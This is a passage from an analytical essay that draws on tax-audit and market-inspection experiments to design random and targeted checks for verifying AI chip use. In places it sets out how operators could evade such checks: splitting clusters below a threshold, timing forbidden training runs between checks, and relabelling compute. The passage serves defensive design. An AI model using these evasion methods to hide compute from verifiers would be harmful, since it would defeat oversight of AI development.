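The third experiment, reported in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011), used a representative sample of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and did not audit the other half. The audits showed how much people evade when they don't know that an audit is coming.

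How much tax people evaded depended almost entirely on who reported the income. Danish employers and banks report much of what they pay people directly to the tax authority, which is called third-party reporting. According to NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark*, a summary of the working paper, people evaded tax on 0.2% to 0.9% of the income that third parties reported and about 37% of self-reported income. Self-reported income was only about 5% of the total but accounted for 87% of the evasion that the auditors found.

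The Danish experiment also included letters that threatened an audit with a probability of either 50% or 100%. Bérgolo and colleagues note that the letters raised reported income, but that raising the probability from 50% to 100% added only 0.025% to it. This doesn't show that Danes ignore probabilities, because hiding wages that an employer has already reported is pointless whether or not an audit follows.

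For chips, the equivalent of an employer's report is a record that the operator doesn't control, such as the manufacturer's sales register or data from a network tap. The Danish figures suggest that such records could deter cheating on whatever they cover without frequent checks. The verifier could then concentrate its checks on chips and workloads that nobody else records, because cheating is likely to move there. But the record has to come from someone independent, because a data-centre company owned by the AI developer could agree with the developer on a false account, as firms can collude over VAT invoices.

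### Operators that can calculate the odds

More than 75% of the Uruguayan firms had five or fewer employees. An operator with 100,000 chips has lawyers and engineers who can estimate its chance of being caught, and enough money at stake to make that worth doing. Minnesota's high earners are the closest comparison in these experiments, and even telling them that their returns would certainly be examined didn't reliably make them report more.

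If firms did see the audit as a negotiation, chip rules could have the same problem wherever their meaning is open to argument. An operator might claim that a suspicious run was a permitted adjustment to an existing model, and argue the point for months. The operator would have less room to dispute a mismatched hash, but could still blame it on a fault.

Operators can also learn the odds from experience, whereas firms face tax audits too rarely to learn much this way. A firm with an 11.7% chance of an audit over three years can expect one about every 24 years. An operator that faces random checks every 19 days on average would see about 19 in a year, enough to estimate the average rate with a standard error of about 23%. After that many checks, operators would be unlikely to overestimate the odds as much as firms in Uruguay did, and the checks might also become too routine to frighten anyone.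 With an average gap of 134 days, 19 checks would take seven years.

Keeping the average rate secret would therefore gain the verifier little if checks are frequent. Some tax authorities don't keep it secret anyway. The American one publishes its audit activity, and it audited roughly 1% of corporate returns in 2015, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Boo! Does Merely Mentioning an Audit Increase Taxpayer Compliance?*

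An operator who is checked often could also learn how little each check detects. In Kasper and Alm's laboratory experiment, reported in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance*, audits that detected most of the undeclared income improved later compliance, while ineffective audits made it worse. If operators react the same way, doubling the sensitivity of checks is better than doubling their rate, although the two are equivalent in the detection formula.

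The near-zero elasticity in Uruguay is weak evidence that checking chips more often would fail. Suppose an operator would lose four times its gain if caught, so that cheating stops being profitable at a detection probability of 20%. Raising that probability from 10% to 25% would then make cheating unprofitable. In Uruguay, where the penalty was less than a third of the unpaid tax, evasion remained profitable after the same increase.

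## Random tax audits in Norway and how long their effect lasts

The letters in Uruguay and Minnesota warned of audits to come. People may also behave differently after an audit, and if that change lasted for years, a verifier could wait longer before checking again. Norway's tax authority has produced some of the best evidence by auditing people at random and following their later tax returns. On average the audits improved compliance for years, but much of the improvement may have come from people who had made honest mistakes.

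### The 2013 experiment

In Norway, as in Denmark, employers and banks report most income directly to the tax authority, which sends each taxpayer a return that is already filled in. Taxpayers can then add deductions that nobody else has reported, such as the cost of working away from home. In 2013 the authority identified about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions of this kind and audited a random 15,000 of them. *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) left out the self-employed and compared the later returns of 12,011 audited people with those of 252,537 others.

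These audits were quick, and the authority expected its staff to finish three a day. An auditor checked whether the large deductions were legitimate and asked for documents if necessary. People with unjustified claims paid the missing tax with interest, and the authority could also fine them if it thought they had cheated deliberately. If the auditor could approve a claim from information already on file, nobody contacted the taxpayer, so most people who passed never knew they had been audited.

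The auditors corrected about 20% of the returns. Over the next four years, audited people claimed an average of 6,707 kroner less in deductions than the comparison group (a dollar was worth about eight kroner in 2015). This was more than the audits themselves had disallowed, about 4,500 kroner per person beyond what ordinary checks did in the comparison group.

Without a comparison group, the audits would have looked far more effective than they were. Unaudited people's average claims fell from 49,091 kroner to 29,615 in two years, because the tax authority had picked a year in which their claims were unusually large. A verifier that checks only suspicious-looking operators could mistakenly credit its checks with a return to normal that would have happened anyway.

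The authority used the audit results to train a machine-learning model, which gave each taxpayer a risk score from 0 to 1. Auditors corrected only 5% of returns from people who scored below 0.25, and those people's later claims hardly changed. Auditors corrected more than 40% of returns from people who scored above 0.75, whose later claims fell by close to 18,000 kroner over four years. High-risk people were caught more often and for larger amounts, so the larger drop doesn't mean that they were more sensitive to being caught. People in the upper half of the scale cut their later claims by about two kroner for each krone that auditors disallowed, and this ratio didn't differ significantly between risk groups.

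For the 2014 tax year, the tax authority audited all 6,500 people whose scores were above a cutoff. Løyland and colleagues compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it. The audited group claimed 10,858 kroner less in the first year, 6,768 less in the second and 3,740 less in the third, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. The effect shrank by about 40% a year, a half-life of roughly 16 months. Some of that decline may have occurred because people's claims shrink anyway after an unusually large year, leaving less for an audit to deter, rather than because deterrence faded.

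### Better compliance without penalties

An earlier series of random audits, from 2009 to 2011, covered only the "Other deductions" line of the tax return. The authority audited about one in ten people who had claimed between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner there. Hebous, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?*, report that 1,238 of the 3,476 people audited couldn't justify their claims. They had to pay the tax they owed, but the authority fined only 1.5% of them.

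The people who failed the audit claimed less for years afterwards. The estimated size and duration of this drop depend on the comparison group. The middle column below, from a 2019 draft of *Behavioral Responses to Tax Audits*, compares the people who failed with everyone the authority didn't audit. The right-hand column compares them only with unaudited people who had similar characteristics before the audit.

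| Years after the audit | Change in claims, against all unaudited people (kroner) | Change in claims, against similar unaudited people (kroner) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2,876 | −4,313 |
| 2 | −1,858 | −3,161 |
| 3 | −1,091 | −2,878 |
| 4 | −1,045 | −2,877 |
| 5 | −1,219 | −3,451 |
| 6 | −405 | −2,537 |

In the middle column, the effect falls from 12% of the average claim in the first year to 5% in the fifth, and the sixth-year figure could easily be zero. In the right-hand column, more than half of the first-year effect remains in the sixth year. The version of the study published in 2023 concludes that compliance improved for six years. Neither comparison is perfect, because nobody knows which of the unaudited people would have failed an audit.

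People who passed the audit didn't detectably change their claims. Many of them knew they had been audited because the authority had asked them for documents, so this is some evidence that passing an audit doesn't encourage people to cheat.

### Fear or better understanding

One interpretation is deterrence. People caught once may expect the authority to watch them more closely, or may find the experience unpleasant enough to avoid repeating it even without a fine. The other is that people learn from an audit which expenses they can deduct. According to the published study, the results are consistent with deterrence, but learning could also have played a part.

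Several details favor learning as the explanation. In years without an audit, the people who failed usually claimed less on this line than the people who passed, which one would not expect of habitual cheats. Only 14% of those who failed were self-employed, compared with 25% of those who passed. Self-employed people have more complicated returns and probably know the rules better. The audits also had no visible effect on reported income, although a general fear of the tax authority should have affected that too. This test is weak because third parties report most Norwegians' income. Hebous and colleagues found no effect among the self-employed either, but only about 170 of them had failed the audit.

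*Comparing compliance effects and costs of hard and soft tax enforcement* (Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Norwegian experiment on about 15,000 people with very high risk scores. The tax authority audited a random third of them and sent another third a letter. The letter said that six out of ten people in their situation make mistakes with deductions like theirs, and invited them to look again. The letter reduced claims that year and the next. Audits reduced claims five times as much, at five times the cost, but that figure includes deductions the auditors themselves disallowed. The letter also mentioned random checks, so it may have frightened people as well as informed them.

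### Deliberate evaders in Denmark

A Danish study, *Dynamic effects of tax audits and the role of intentions* (Christiansen, 2024), separated honest mistakes from deliberate evasion more directly. It used more than 17,000 random audits of self-employed people from 2006 to 2017, in which the auditors had recorded each person's apparent willingness to follow the rules. Christiansen compared audited people with people whose audits were still to come, according to his summary of the study, *Tax Audits* (2024).

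Audited taxpayers who seemed to have made honest mistakes paid more tax for years afterwards. Over five years, the increase totaled 340% of the tax the audit had uncovered. Among those who seemed to have evaded tax deliberately, payments rose by only 38% of the amount uncovered in the short run, and the lasting effect was negligible.

These categories depend on the auditors' impressions. Auditors could have classed an evader with a good excuse as honest, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are. But they may also have judged people honest because they were cooperative, and cooperative people might improve more after an audit whatever their original intentions.

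The Danish result also doesn't show that deliberate evaders ignore the risk of an audit. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025), a review in EconPol Forum, points out that in the standard model an audit has no effect on later behavior, because taxpayers already know the odds and learn nothing new from the audit. An evader who had judged the odds correctly would keep evading after being caught once, but might still stop if audits became more frequent or penalties rose.

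In a laboratory experiment by Kasper and Alm with 333 participants, relatively honest people also reacted most strongly to being audited. There was no strong evidence that those who had been hiding more of their income changed their behavior after being caught.

Finnish evidence is more encouraging. According to VATT's *New study* (2024), a press release from a Finnish economic research institute, audited firms reported higher profits for at least five years, and this increase in reported profits accounted for a third of the revenue the audits raised. The tax authority chose the firms because they looked risky, so some were probably evading tax on purpose. But others may just have had bad bookkeeping, and the results don't separate the two.

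### The bomb crater effect

In many laboratory experiments, people cheat more just after an audit. The economist Luigi Mittone named this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers who hid in fresh craters because they thought another bomb was unlikely to land in the same place. *Misperception of chance and loss repair* (Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger, 2007) describes compliance dropping right after an audit and recovering several rounds later, as people start to feel another is due.

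Neither the gambler's fallacy nor loss repair seems enough to explain why people declare less after an audit. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a random event is less likely to happen again if it has just happened, and loss repair is cheating more to win back the money lost to a penalty. Kasper and Alm cite several experiments in which people who had passed the audit, and so had no loss to repair, also declared less afterwards. One of these is *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies* (Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues, 2009). In *The bomb-crater effect of tax audits*, Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro measured what participants believed about the odds of an audit and found a strong short-run effect even among those who judged them correctly.

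The drop in honesty after an audit may also be partly an illusion. Kasper and Alm report that in earlier laboratory work, covered in Alm and Kasper's *Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?*, honesty rose and fell even without audits. People who have just declared everything tend to declare less in the next round whether or not they were audited. A drop after an audit is therefore weak evidence that the audit caused it, unless unaudited people show a smaller drop.

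In most field studies, people report more income after an audit, the opposite of a bomb crater effect. Kleven and colleagues found a substantial increase among Danes and concluded that the audit had raised their estimate of the chance of being caught. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied a random audit program covering more than 53,000 British tax returns, and Kasper and Alm summarize the effect as a rise in reported income that lasted at least five years. But averages can hide a different reaction among people who passed. In two other studies, one British and one American, people reported less income after an audit if the auditors had found nothing wrong.

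Beer and colleagues' review adds evidence from about 380,000 self-employed Americans. More than 3,000 had a face-to-face audit of their 2014 return, and almost 14,000 had an audit by mail. The researchers compared the audited people with unaudited people, weighted to match on more than 200 variables. Face-to-face audits that began before the next return was due raised reported tax by 42% over two years. Mail audits that began before that deadline lowered it by 3% in the first year and 6% in the second. But mail audits that began after people had filed their next return raised reported tax by 26%.

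Nobody has explained why timing made such a difference. The gambler's fallacy is a poor explanation for the fall. In a survey, most people who had been through a mail audit said they had never been audited, so they would have had no reason to think another audit was less likely. They may instead have concluded that the tax authority was easy to fool, which would fit Kasper and Alm's finding about ineffective audits.

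### Keeping the odds the same after a pass

The bomb crater effect would do little harm to chip verification as long as operators were wrong to believe that a check is less likely just after the last one. If checks arrive at random, every 19 days on average, there is a 41% chance that the next one comes within ten days of the last. An operator that starts a forbidden run straight after passing a check is therefore no safer than one that starts at any other time.

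The verifier could make the belief true, however, by always waiting at least ten days between checks. Suppose it does this while keeping the same 19-day average. If a check detects only training under way at that moment, and the operator can pause its run, the operator could train for ten days after each check and then stop until the next one. A run that needs 60 days of training would take six of these periods, or about 105 days in total, with no risk of detection. Under the fully random schedule, with a sensitivity of 0.5, the same run would face an 80% risk.

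Passing a check must therefore not change the chance of another check at any given time, either for an individual chip or for an operator as a whole. It would also help if operators didn't notice some of the checks they passed, just as most Norwegians who passed an audit in 2013 didn't notice it. This may be possible with power meters, but a location ping usually travels through the operator's own network, where the operator could notice it.

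The verifier also shouldn't count on a check to keep deterring an operator for years. Some operators will misunderstand new rules, for example by misclassifying a training run, and one check with a clear explanation could improve their compliance for a long time. But a company that hides a run already knows the run is forbidden. If the verifier relied on the Norwegian results and checked each operator at random only once every five years on average, a 60-day run would have a 1.6% chance of detection, again assuming snapshots and a sensitivity of 0.5. By the G/(G + L) rule, that would deter the company only if its loss from being caught were at least about 60 times its gain from cheating.

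## Random or targeted audits, and how firms exploit known rules

The schedules described so far give every chip or every operator the same chance of being checked. Tax authorities instead mostly target people and firms that look suspicious or important, and use random audits for research. Targeting usually finds more cheating per audit, but it leaves some people at little risk of an audit, and they may be able to work that out.

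### Two kinds of audit at the IRS

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, runs both random and targeted audits. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) pools 105,167 of its random audits of tax returns for 2006 to 2013. The IRS deliberately selects extra high earners, so 12,003 of the people audited were in the top 1%, and researchers weight the results to represent everyone who files a return. The auditor checks the whole return against the taxpayer's records, reports from employers and banks, and what similar people usually declare.

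All other IRS audits are called operational audits. They range from letters to detailed examinations of very rich people, and the IRS picks most of the subjects because it expects to find something wrong. Many operational audits cover only the suspicious parts of the return, according to the IRS working paper *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns* (Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). Audit rates vary widely with income. Between 2007 and 2013 the IRS audited 17% of the top 0.01% of earners each year, while the rate for all individuals fell from 1% in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014.

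In the random audits, 4.0% of people's true income was missing from their returns, and about half of the missing income belonged to sole proprietors. Random audits are mainly useful for what they reveal about people the IRS didn't audit. Plumley and colleagues used them to estimate that each dollar spent on individual audits of all kinds raises about $3 directly, and another $5 to $20 because other taxpayers report more honestly when the audit rate is higher. The $5 to $20 estimate comes from comparing misreporting with earlier changes in audit rates, which is weaker evidence than an experiment. Still, it suggests that taxpayers respond to the odds of an audit more than the Uruguayan letters implied.

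### Why risk scores need random audits

A risk score predicts how likely an auditor is to find a problem with a return. To build one, a tax authority needs returns that auditors have already checked. If it uses only returns from targeted audits, the scores will reflect its existing suspicions, and a type of evasion may score low because nobody has looked for it. The Norwegian model described earlier avoided this because the tax authority trained it on random audits.

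Random audits are also the only good way to find out whether a score works. Suppose an authority audits the 100 highest-scoring returns out of 1,000 and finds errors in 40. The score would be worthless if 40% of the other 900 returns also contained errors, so the authority audits 100 of those at random and finds errors in five. There are then probably about 45 bad returns among the 900, so the score put slightly under half of all bad returns in its top tenth. The estimate is rough, because five out of 100 is compatible with anything from about 15 to about 100 bad returns.

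Random audits need to be repeated because people change how they cheat. Guyton and colleagues mention no random audits of U.S. partnerships more recent than those in 1982.

### Evasion that random audits miss

Guyton and colleagues show that the random audits understated tax evasion by the richest Americans. Auditors found 4% to 5% of income missing through most of the income distribution, but only 0.6% in the top 0.01%. Operational audits of the top 0.01% turned up $967 million a year in unpaid tax. Even if every rich person the IRS didn't audit was honest, that would be at least 1.2% of the tax this group owed, while the random audits had put the figure below 0.05%. There were few random audits at the very top, so chance could explain the difference between those two numbers. But if the operational audits caught half or less of the group's evasion, the gap would be too large for chance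 to explain.

Some of the missing money was abroad. In 2008 the American government began a crackdown on hidden foreign accounts. Some foreign banks handed over their records, and many taxpayers came forward because disclosing an account protected them from prosecution. This gave researchers a list of probable evaders, a few of whom had already been through a random audit. In 98 of those audits, the auditor had specifically checked whether the taxpayer was reporting foreign accounts properly, and had flagged a problem in fewer than five.

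The sensitivity of these audits, in the sense used for chips, was about 4% at most. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because anyone an auditor caught would have stopped hiding the account and so wouldn't be on the list. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appeared on the lists of probable evaders, far more than the random audits had suggested. The random selection had included evaders, but the auditors failed to detect their evasion.

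The other large gap concerned private businesses whose owners pay the tax on the profits. Auditors examining an owner rarely opened the business's books, and they found only 4.6% of this income missing, compared with 37% for sole proprietors. When the IRS audited 4,515 such businesses directly, in a separate random program for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% of their net income missing. Both programs chose whom to audit at random, so random selection did not cause the gap. Guyton and colleagues stress that these limits come from the audit procedures of the time.

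A verifier could make the same mistake with chips. It could pick chips at random and confirm that each one runs approved firmware, but still miss a forbidden training run that uses approved firmware. Or it could check every chip a developer owns and miss a run on chips the developer rents through another company.

Guyton and colleagues extend the Allingham–Sandmo model by letting taxpayers pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely. Concealment is worth that cost only for people with a lot to hide, which would explain why the rich hide their evasion better. It is also worth more when audits are frequent.

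By the same reasoning, more frequent chip checks can push a determined operator from crude cheating to careful cheating. Suppose cheating would gain an operator $100 million, and being caught would cost it that gain plus another $400 million. A check detects open cheating 50% of the time, but only 10% of the time if the operator invests in concealment. If the operator has a 10% chance of being checked, concealment lowers its chance of being caught from 5% to 1%, which is worth $20 million on average. If the chance of a check is 30%, concealment is worth $60 million. If a check is certain, open cheating is a bad bet, but concealed cheating still brings in $50 million on average, before the cost of concealment.

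### Random inspections of factories in Gujarat

The IRS comparison is between two programs with different procedures. An experiment in Gujarat, India, provides a cleaner test of random against targeted selection. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the rate of pollution inspections for a treatment group of plants, and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. The regulator continued to choose which plants to visit for its other inspections.

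Doubling the inspections increased compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose, which suggests that most of the extra visits went to plants where there was little to find. When it chose for itself, the regulator concentrated on the plants it thought were dirtiest. Half of all plants got less than one inspection a year, while the worst might get ten.

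Duflo and colleagues then modeled how the regulator picks its targets and used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, inspections the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information. Better monitoring would have reduced emissions further. The threefold difference comes from a model, not a direct comparison, but it fits what the inspectors found.

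Targeting makes sense for a chip verifier too, but only if it has useful clues about where to look. A factory regulator can learn from earlier visits because a dirty factory tends to stay dirty. But a forbidden training run may last two months at an operator with a clean record, so earlier checks may give no warning. The verifier would need other clues, such as unexplained power use, chip purchases that don't match the declared work, or a tip from an employee. Without them, targeted checks are no better informed than random ones and have worse coverage.

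### Targeting as a contest

Targeting can also deter cheating by making the chance of an audit depend on what people do, which random checks can't. *A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* tests this in a Czech laboratory with 200 participants. In each of 30 rounds, participants received an income of up to 200 crowns and chose how much of it to declare. They paid 60% tax on what they declared and lost everything they had hidden if they were audited. By the G/(G + L) rule, hiding income pays when the chance of an audit is below 60%.

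*A competitive audit selection mechanism with incomplete information* (2025) compares three ways of choosing whom to audit, all with the same expected number of audits. In the first, everyone faced a 40% chance of an audit, so a calculating participant would declare nothing. In the second, the chance rose by 0.4 percentage points for each crown a person declared below the average of the other four people in their group. The third applied the same formula to the amount people had hidden, as if the authority had an independent estimate of everyone's income. Theory predicts average declarations of 0, 50 and 60 crowns respectively, out of an average income of 100.

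As predicted, targeting audits based on declarations improved compliance, and targeting them based on hidden income improved it more. But the second method audited poorer participants more often, because someone with a low income can't declare much, while richer participants could hide a large amount and still look normal. The gain in revenue over random audits was small and not statistically significant.

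For chips, this means that a score used to target audits needs at least one input that the operator doesn't control. If the score relies only on what operators report about themselves, a small honest company with an unusual workload might attract many checks, while a large developer could hide a forbidden run behind an ordinary-looking declaration.

### Spanish firms just below €6 million

Firms can exploit a selection rule even if they know only part of it, and sometimes the authority publishes the important part. In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority monitors firms with more than €6 million in annual revenue, and it has more auditors per firm than the rest of the authority. Tax rates are the same above and below that threshold, so the only immediate reason to stay below it is to avoid the unit's monitoring.

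Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts of firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. Far more firms than expected reported revenue just below €6 million. Firms near that threshold reduced their reported revenue by about €94,000 (1.6%) on average. Many didn't react at all, and those that did cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000 (4.6% to 8.7%).

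Relative to revenue, firms just below the line reported spending more on materials and less on wages than their neighbors. This fits firms that hide some of their sales, exaggerate their purchases and pay some of their staff off the books. If firms had instead stayed small by really selling less, one would expect those just below the line to be unusually productive and to spend less on both materials and wages as a share of revenue. Reported taxable profits were about 5% of revenue below the line and 6% above it, and this gap continued well away from the line.

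The reaction was strongest in sectors such as wholesale and heavy manufacturing, whose sales to other businesses leave a paper trail. It was weaker among shops and restaurants. Extra auditors are apparently more threatening when they have records to check. For chips, this suggests that logs and inspections work better together than either would alone.

### Ecuadorian firms that found new costs

When Ecuador's tax authority told firms what it knew, they moved their evasion elsewhere. In 2011 and 2012, the authority compared firms' tax returns with records from their customers, credit card companies and banks, then notified nearly 8,000 firms that they seemed to have underreported revenue and asked them to correct their returns. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) reports that only 10% to 20% of the firms did so. Some never received the notice, but most appear to have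 ignored it, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

When the notice stated the revenue that the authority had calculated, 36% of the firms that responded corrected their revenue to exactly that amount, and firms that adjusted their revenue added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. When the notice didn't state the figure, they added only 36 cents. In both cases they also reported new costs, worth 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. The most common category was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

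The authority's sample notice describes a firm that declared revenue of $190,500 when the authority's records showed $255,300. If it responded to the notice as firms did on average, the firm would add about $60,300 of revenue and $57,900 of costs, so its taxable profit would rise by only about $2,400.

Carrillo and colleagues do not think these were honest firms correcting sloppy returns. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and more than half of the notices concerned discrepancies above $50,000. The offset in costs was also similar in size for small and large discrepancies.

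Firms had been adapting to the audit rule even before the notices. The exact method of selection was confidential, but tax officials said that a firm's reported profit as a share of its revenue was a key factor, and many owners and accountants said they paid close attention to that ratio. A firm that wants to declare $100 in profit looks more plausible with $1,000 of revenue than with $1 million. Firms therefore benefit from leaving out both revenue and genuine costs, and 26% of returns declared lower costs than the tax authority's records showed.

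This limits the lesson of the Danish experiment, in which people hardly ever evaded tax on income that their employers had reported. An employee has few ways to offset a known salary, but a business can invent expenses, and a chip operator is more like the business. If a power meter or a network tap shows how much computing the operator did, it can no longer hide the total, but it can describe forbidden training as customer requests, failed jobs or internal testing. The verifier should therefore draw more of its samples from whichever category is hardest to check.

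### What audits cost honest firms

A tax audit is a lot of work for the firm even if the auditor finds nothing. In Finland, the firm has to provide accounts, receipts and contracts, explain how it manages its payroll and finances, and discuss the findings with the auditor. *How Do Firms Respond to Risk-based Tax Audits?* (Harju, Kotakorpi and colleagues, 2024), the source of the Finnish results on later compliance described earlier, examines whether targeted audits do more serious damage. It compares audited firms with similar firms that the tax authority didn't audit.

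About 4.6% of the comparison firms went bankrupt, compared with roughly 6.4% of the audited firms, a rate 39% higher. All of the increase came from firms that had broken the rules. Firms that passed their audit were no more likely to go bankrupt or close than unaudited firms. Some of the firms that broke the rules may have stayed in business only by underpaying their tax.

The authority chose which firms to audit by secret rules rather than at random, so the audited firms may have differed from the others in ways that matching couldn't remove. The firms that passed are still a reasonable guide to what happens when an authority audits an honest firm by mistake. However, bankruptcy is a crude measure that doesn't capture staff time or accountants' fees.

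Random audits place those smaller burdens on many more honest people. The Norwegian results imply that, among people with low risk scores, about 19 audits find nothing to correct for every one that leads to a correction. Among people with high scores, the figure is at most 1.5. But an audit that finds nothing can be almost no burden to the person audited, since the Norwegian authority never contacted most of the people who passed.

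An honest chip operator would lose some computing and staff time to checks, and might worry about its trade secrets. Automated checks that reveal only a pass or a fail keep these burdens small, but they may have the same weakness as the IRS's random audits. A verifier that uses quick checks for its random sample and thorough ones only for suspects will never learn what the quick checks miss. At least a few of the random checks should be as thorough as the verifier's most thorough checks of suspects.

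### Clusters just below a threshold

A chip agreement with a size threshold would encourage operators to stay just below it, as in Spain. Suppose the verifier makes snapshot checks of every cluster of 10,000 chips or more, at random and every 19 days on average, and never checks smaller ones. As before, a 60-day training run in a large cluster then has an 80% chance of detection. An operator with 49,500 chips could avoid these checks entirely by building five clusters of 9,900.

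It wouldn't need to connect them, because 9,900 H100s running at their full rated speed can perform 10^25 operations in about 12 days. Splitting up a data centre is also a much bigger step than hiding a few percent of revenue, as Spanish firms did, and it needn't involve lying.

The verifier could add up all the chips under common control, but operators would argue about what counts as control. A simpler solution is to make the number of checks proportional to the number of chips. At one draw a year for every 1,000 chips, this operator could expect about 50 a year whether it had one site or five. Drawing individual chips from a register, as in Shavit's scheme, keeps checks proportional automatically. If the verifier still wants a threshold for its most expensive inspections, clusters below it should still face some chance of a thorough check.

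### Dividing 100 checks

Suppose a verifier can make 100 checks a year across 50 operators of similar size, and it has rated ten of them as suspicious using a risk score. How should the verifier divide the checks?

One answer is to set aside enough random checks to make cheating unprofitable for everyone, and target the rest. With checks of sensitivity s and a violation that stays detectable for T years, setting the earlier detection formula equal to G/(G + L) gives the number of random checks a year that each operator needs:

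r = ln(1 + G/L) / (sT)

If a run lasts 60 days and its logs are kept for another 90, T is 150/365. If checks also have a sensitivity of 0.5, and a caught operator loses the gain from cheating plus four times that amount, deterring each operator takes 1.09 random checks a year, or 55 for 50 operators. The other 45 checks can go to the ten suspicious operators, on top of their share of the random ones.

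| Random checks | Targeted checks | Detection probability, ten suspicious operators | Detection probability, other 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87% | 0% |
| 55 | 45 | 68% | 20% |
| 100 | 0 | 34% | 34% |

If operators never changed their behavior, full targeting would be slightly better than the mixed plan. If two of the ten suspicious operators and one of the other 40 were cheating, full targeting would catch 1.7 of the three on average, the mixed plan 1.6 and fully random checks 1.0. But under full targeting, any of the 40 that realized it was not a target could cheat without risk of being caught. The mixed plan prevents this and catches only 0.1 fewer cheaters on average.

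The right split between random and targeted checks depends heavily on the penalty. If the further loss is ten times the gain, 24 of the 100 checks need to be random, which leaves 76 for targeting. If it's twice the gain, 99 must be random. If it equals the gain, the verifier would need 169 random checks, so it can't deter everyone with a budget of 100. It would then have to raise the penalty, pay for more checks or keep logs for longer.

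The 55 random checks must be drawn at random from all 50 operators, and an operator must stay in the draw after passing. About a third of operators will get no random check in a given year, which is fine as long as none of them knows it in advance. The verifier shouldn't reveal whether a check was random or targeted. An operator that gets five or six checks in a year will probably guess that it's under suspicion. The others may guess that they aren't, but they will still face the 20% risk.

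About 44 of each year's random checks will fall on the 40 operators with low scores, and these checks test whether the score is reliable. Even if all 44 found no cheating, roughly 13% of these operators could be cheating at any time, given a sensitivity of 0.5. The verifier would need to pool several years of results before using the score to allocate a larger share of the budget.

This assumes that the checks work equally well on every operator. If an operator's concealment reduces the checks' sensitivity to 0.05, close to that of the IRS audits for foreign accounts, the mixed plan has an 11% chance of catching that operator if it's one of the ten suspicious ones and a 2% chance if it isn't. Using all 100 checks on the ten would raise the chance of catching a suspicious operator only to 19%, still just too low to deter it. The verifier would therefore have to make the checks more thorough.

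## Chilean fish sellers who learned the inspection schedule

Fish sellers in Chile had to work out the inspection rules from the inspections themselves, whereas the Spanish and Ecuadorian firms at least partly knew the audit rules they adapted to. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, let researchers randomize which markets its inspectors would visit and on what kind of schedule. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) reports that predictable inspections did little to reduce illegal sales, and that sellers seem to have learned from more frequent inspections how to get around them.

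### Inspectors and mystery shoppers

The experiment covered 280 street markets in central Chile. Sellers rotate among a few markets on set days of the week, and a group that moves together is called a circuit. The researchers assigned 83 of the 106 circuits to inspections. In 39 of these, inspectors were supposed to come at the same times each week, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at 9 a.m. In the other 44, the days changed at random. A separate draw assigned 49 of the 83 circuits to one visit a week and the other 34 to two visits. Sellers caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

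Inspectors' records are a poor measure of hidden sales, so the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers who looked like ordinary customers and asked for hake even when none was on display. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls without knowing which circuits had inspections. Inspectors found hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, and the shoppers found it about three times as often.

Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 17.8 percentage points relative to the control group. But some sellers started hiding their hake, or putting it on ice and claiming they had frozen it before the ban, in August. Counting these sales shrinks the reduction to 13.0 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The next table divides the inspected circuits in two ways, so each circuit appears twice.

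| Inspections | Circuits | Change in stalls selling any hake, in points (95% confidence interval) | Cost per hake saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 39 | −6.0 (−22 to +10) | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable | 44 | −19.2 (−38 to −1) | $4.51 |
| Twice a week | 34 | −7.0 (−26 to +12) | $17.79 |
| Once a week | 49 | −16.2 (−34 to +1) | $4.13 |

Unpredictable visits worked significantly better than predictable ones (p = 0.036), even though both groups received similar numbers of visits, an average of 2.7 per unpredictable circuit and 2.4 per predictable one. Inspectors made fewer visits than planned.

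Sellers seem to have moved their hake to the days and markets that inspectors didn't visit. In the second half of the month, sales fell by about nine points more in circuits where inspectors had rotated among markets than in circuits where they had kept returning to the same market. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because inspectors chose which market to visit within each circuit, partly for convenience.

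The result for frequency is much less certain. Weekly visits reduced sales by 9.2 points more than twice-weekly visits, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). The data are compatible with twice-weekly visits being anywhere from about 7 points better to 26 points worse. Twice-weekly visits cost nearly twice as much, and there's no sign that they reduced sales more.

### What sellers learn from a visit

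An inspection can affect a seller's later behavior in three ways. First, it makes the seller expect more inspections, which deters illegal sales. Second, if visits follow a pattern, each one makes the pattern easier to see. Third, the seller learns what inspectors check and which excuses they accept. For example, a seller who keeps hake in a cooler behind the price board learns whether inspectors open the cooler.

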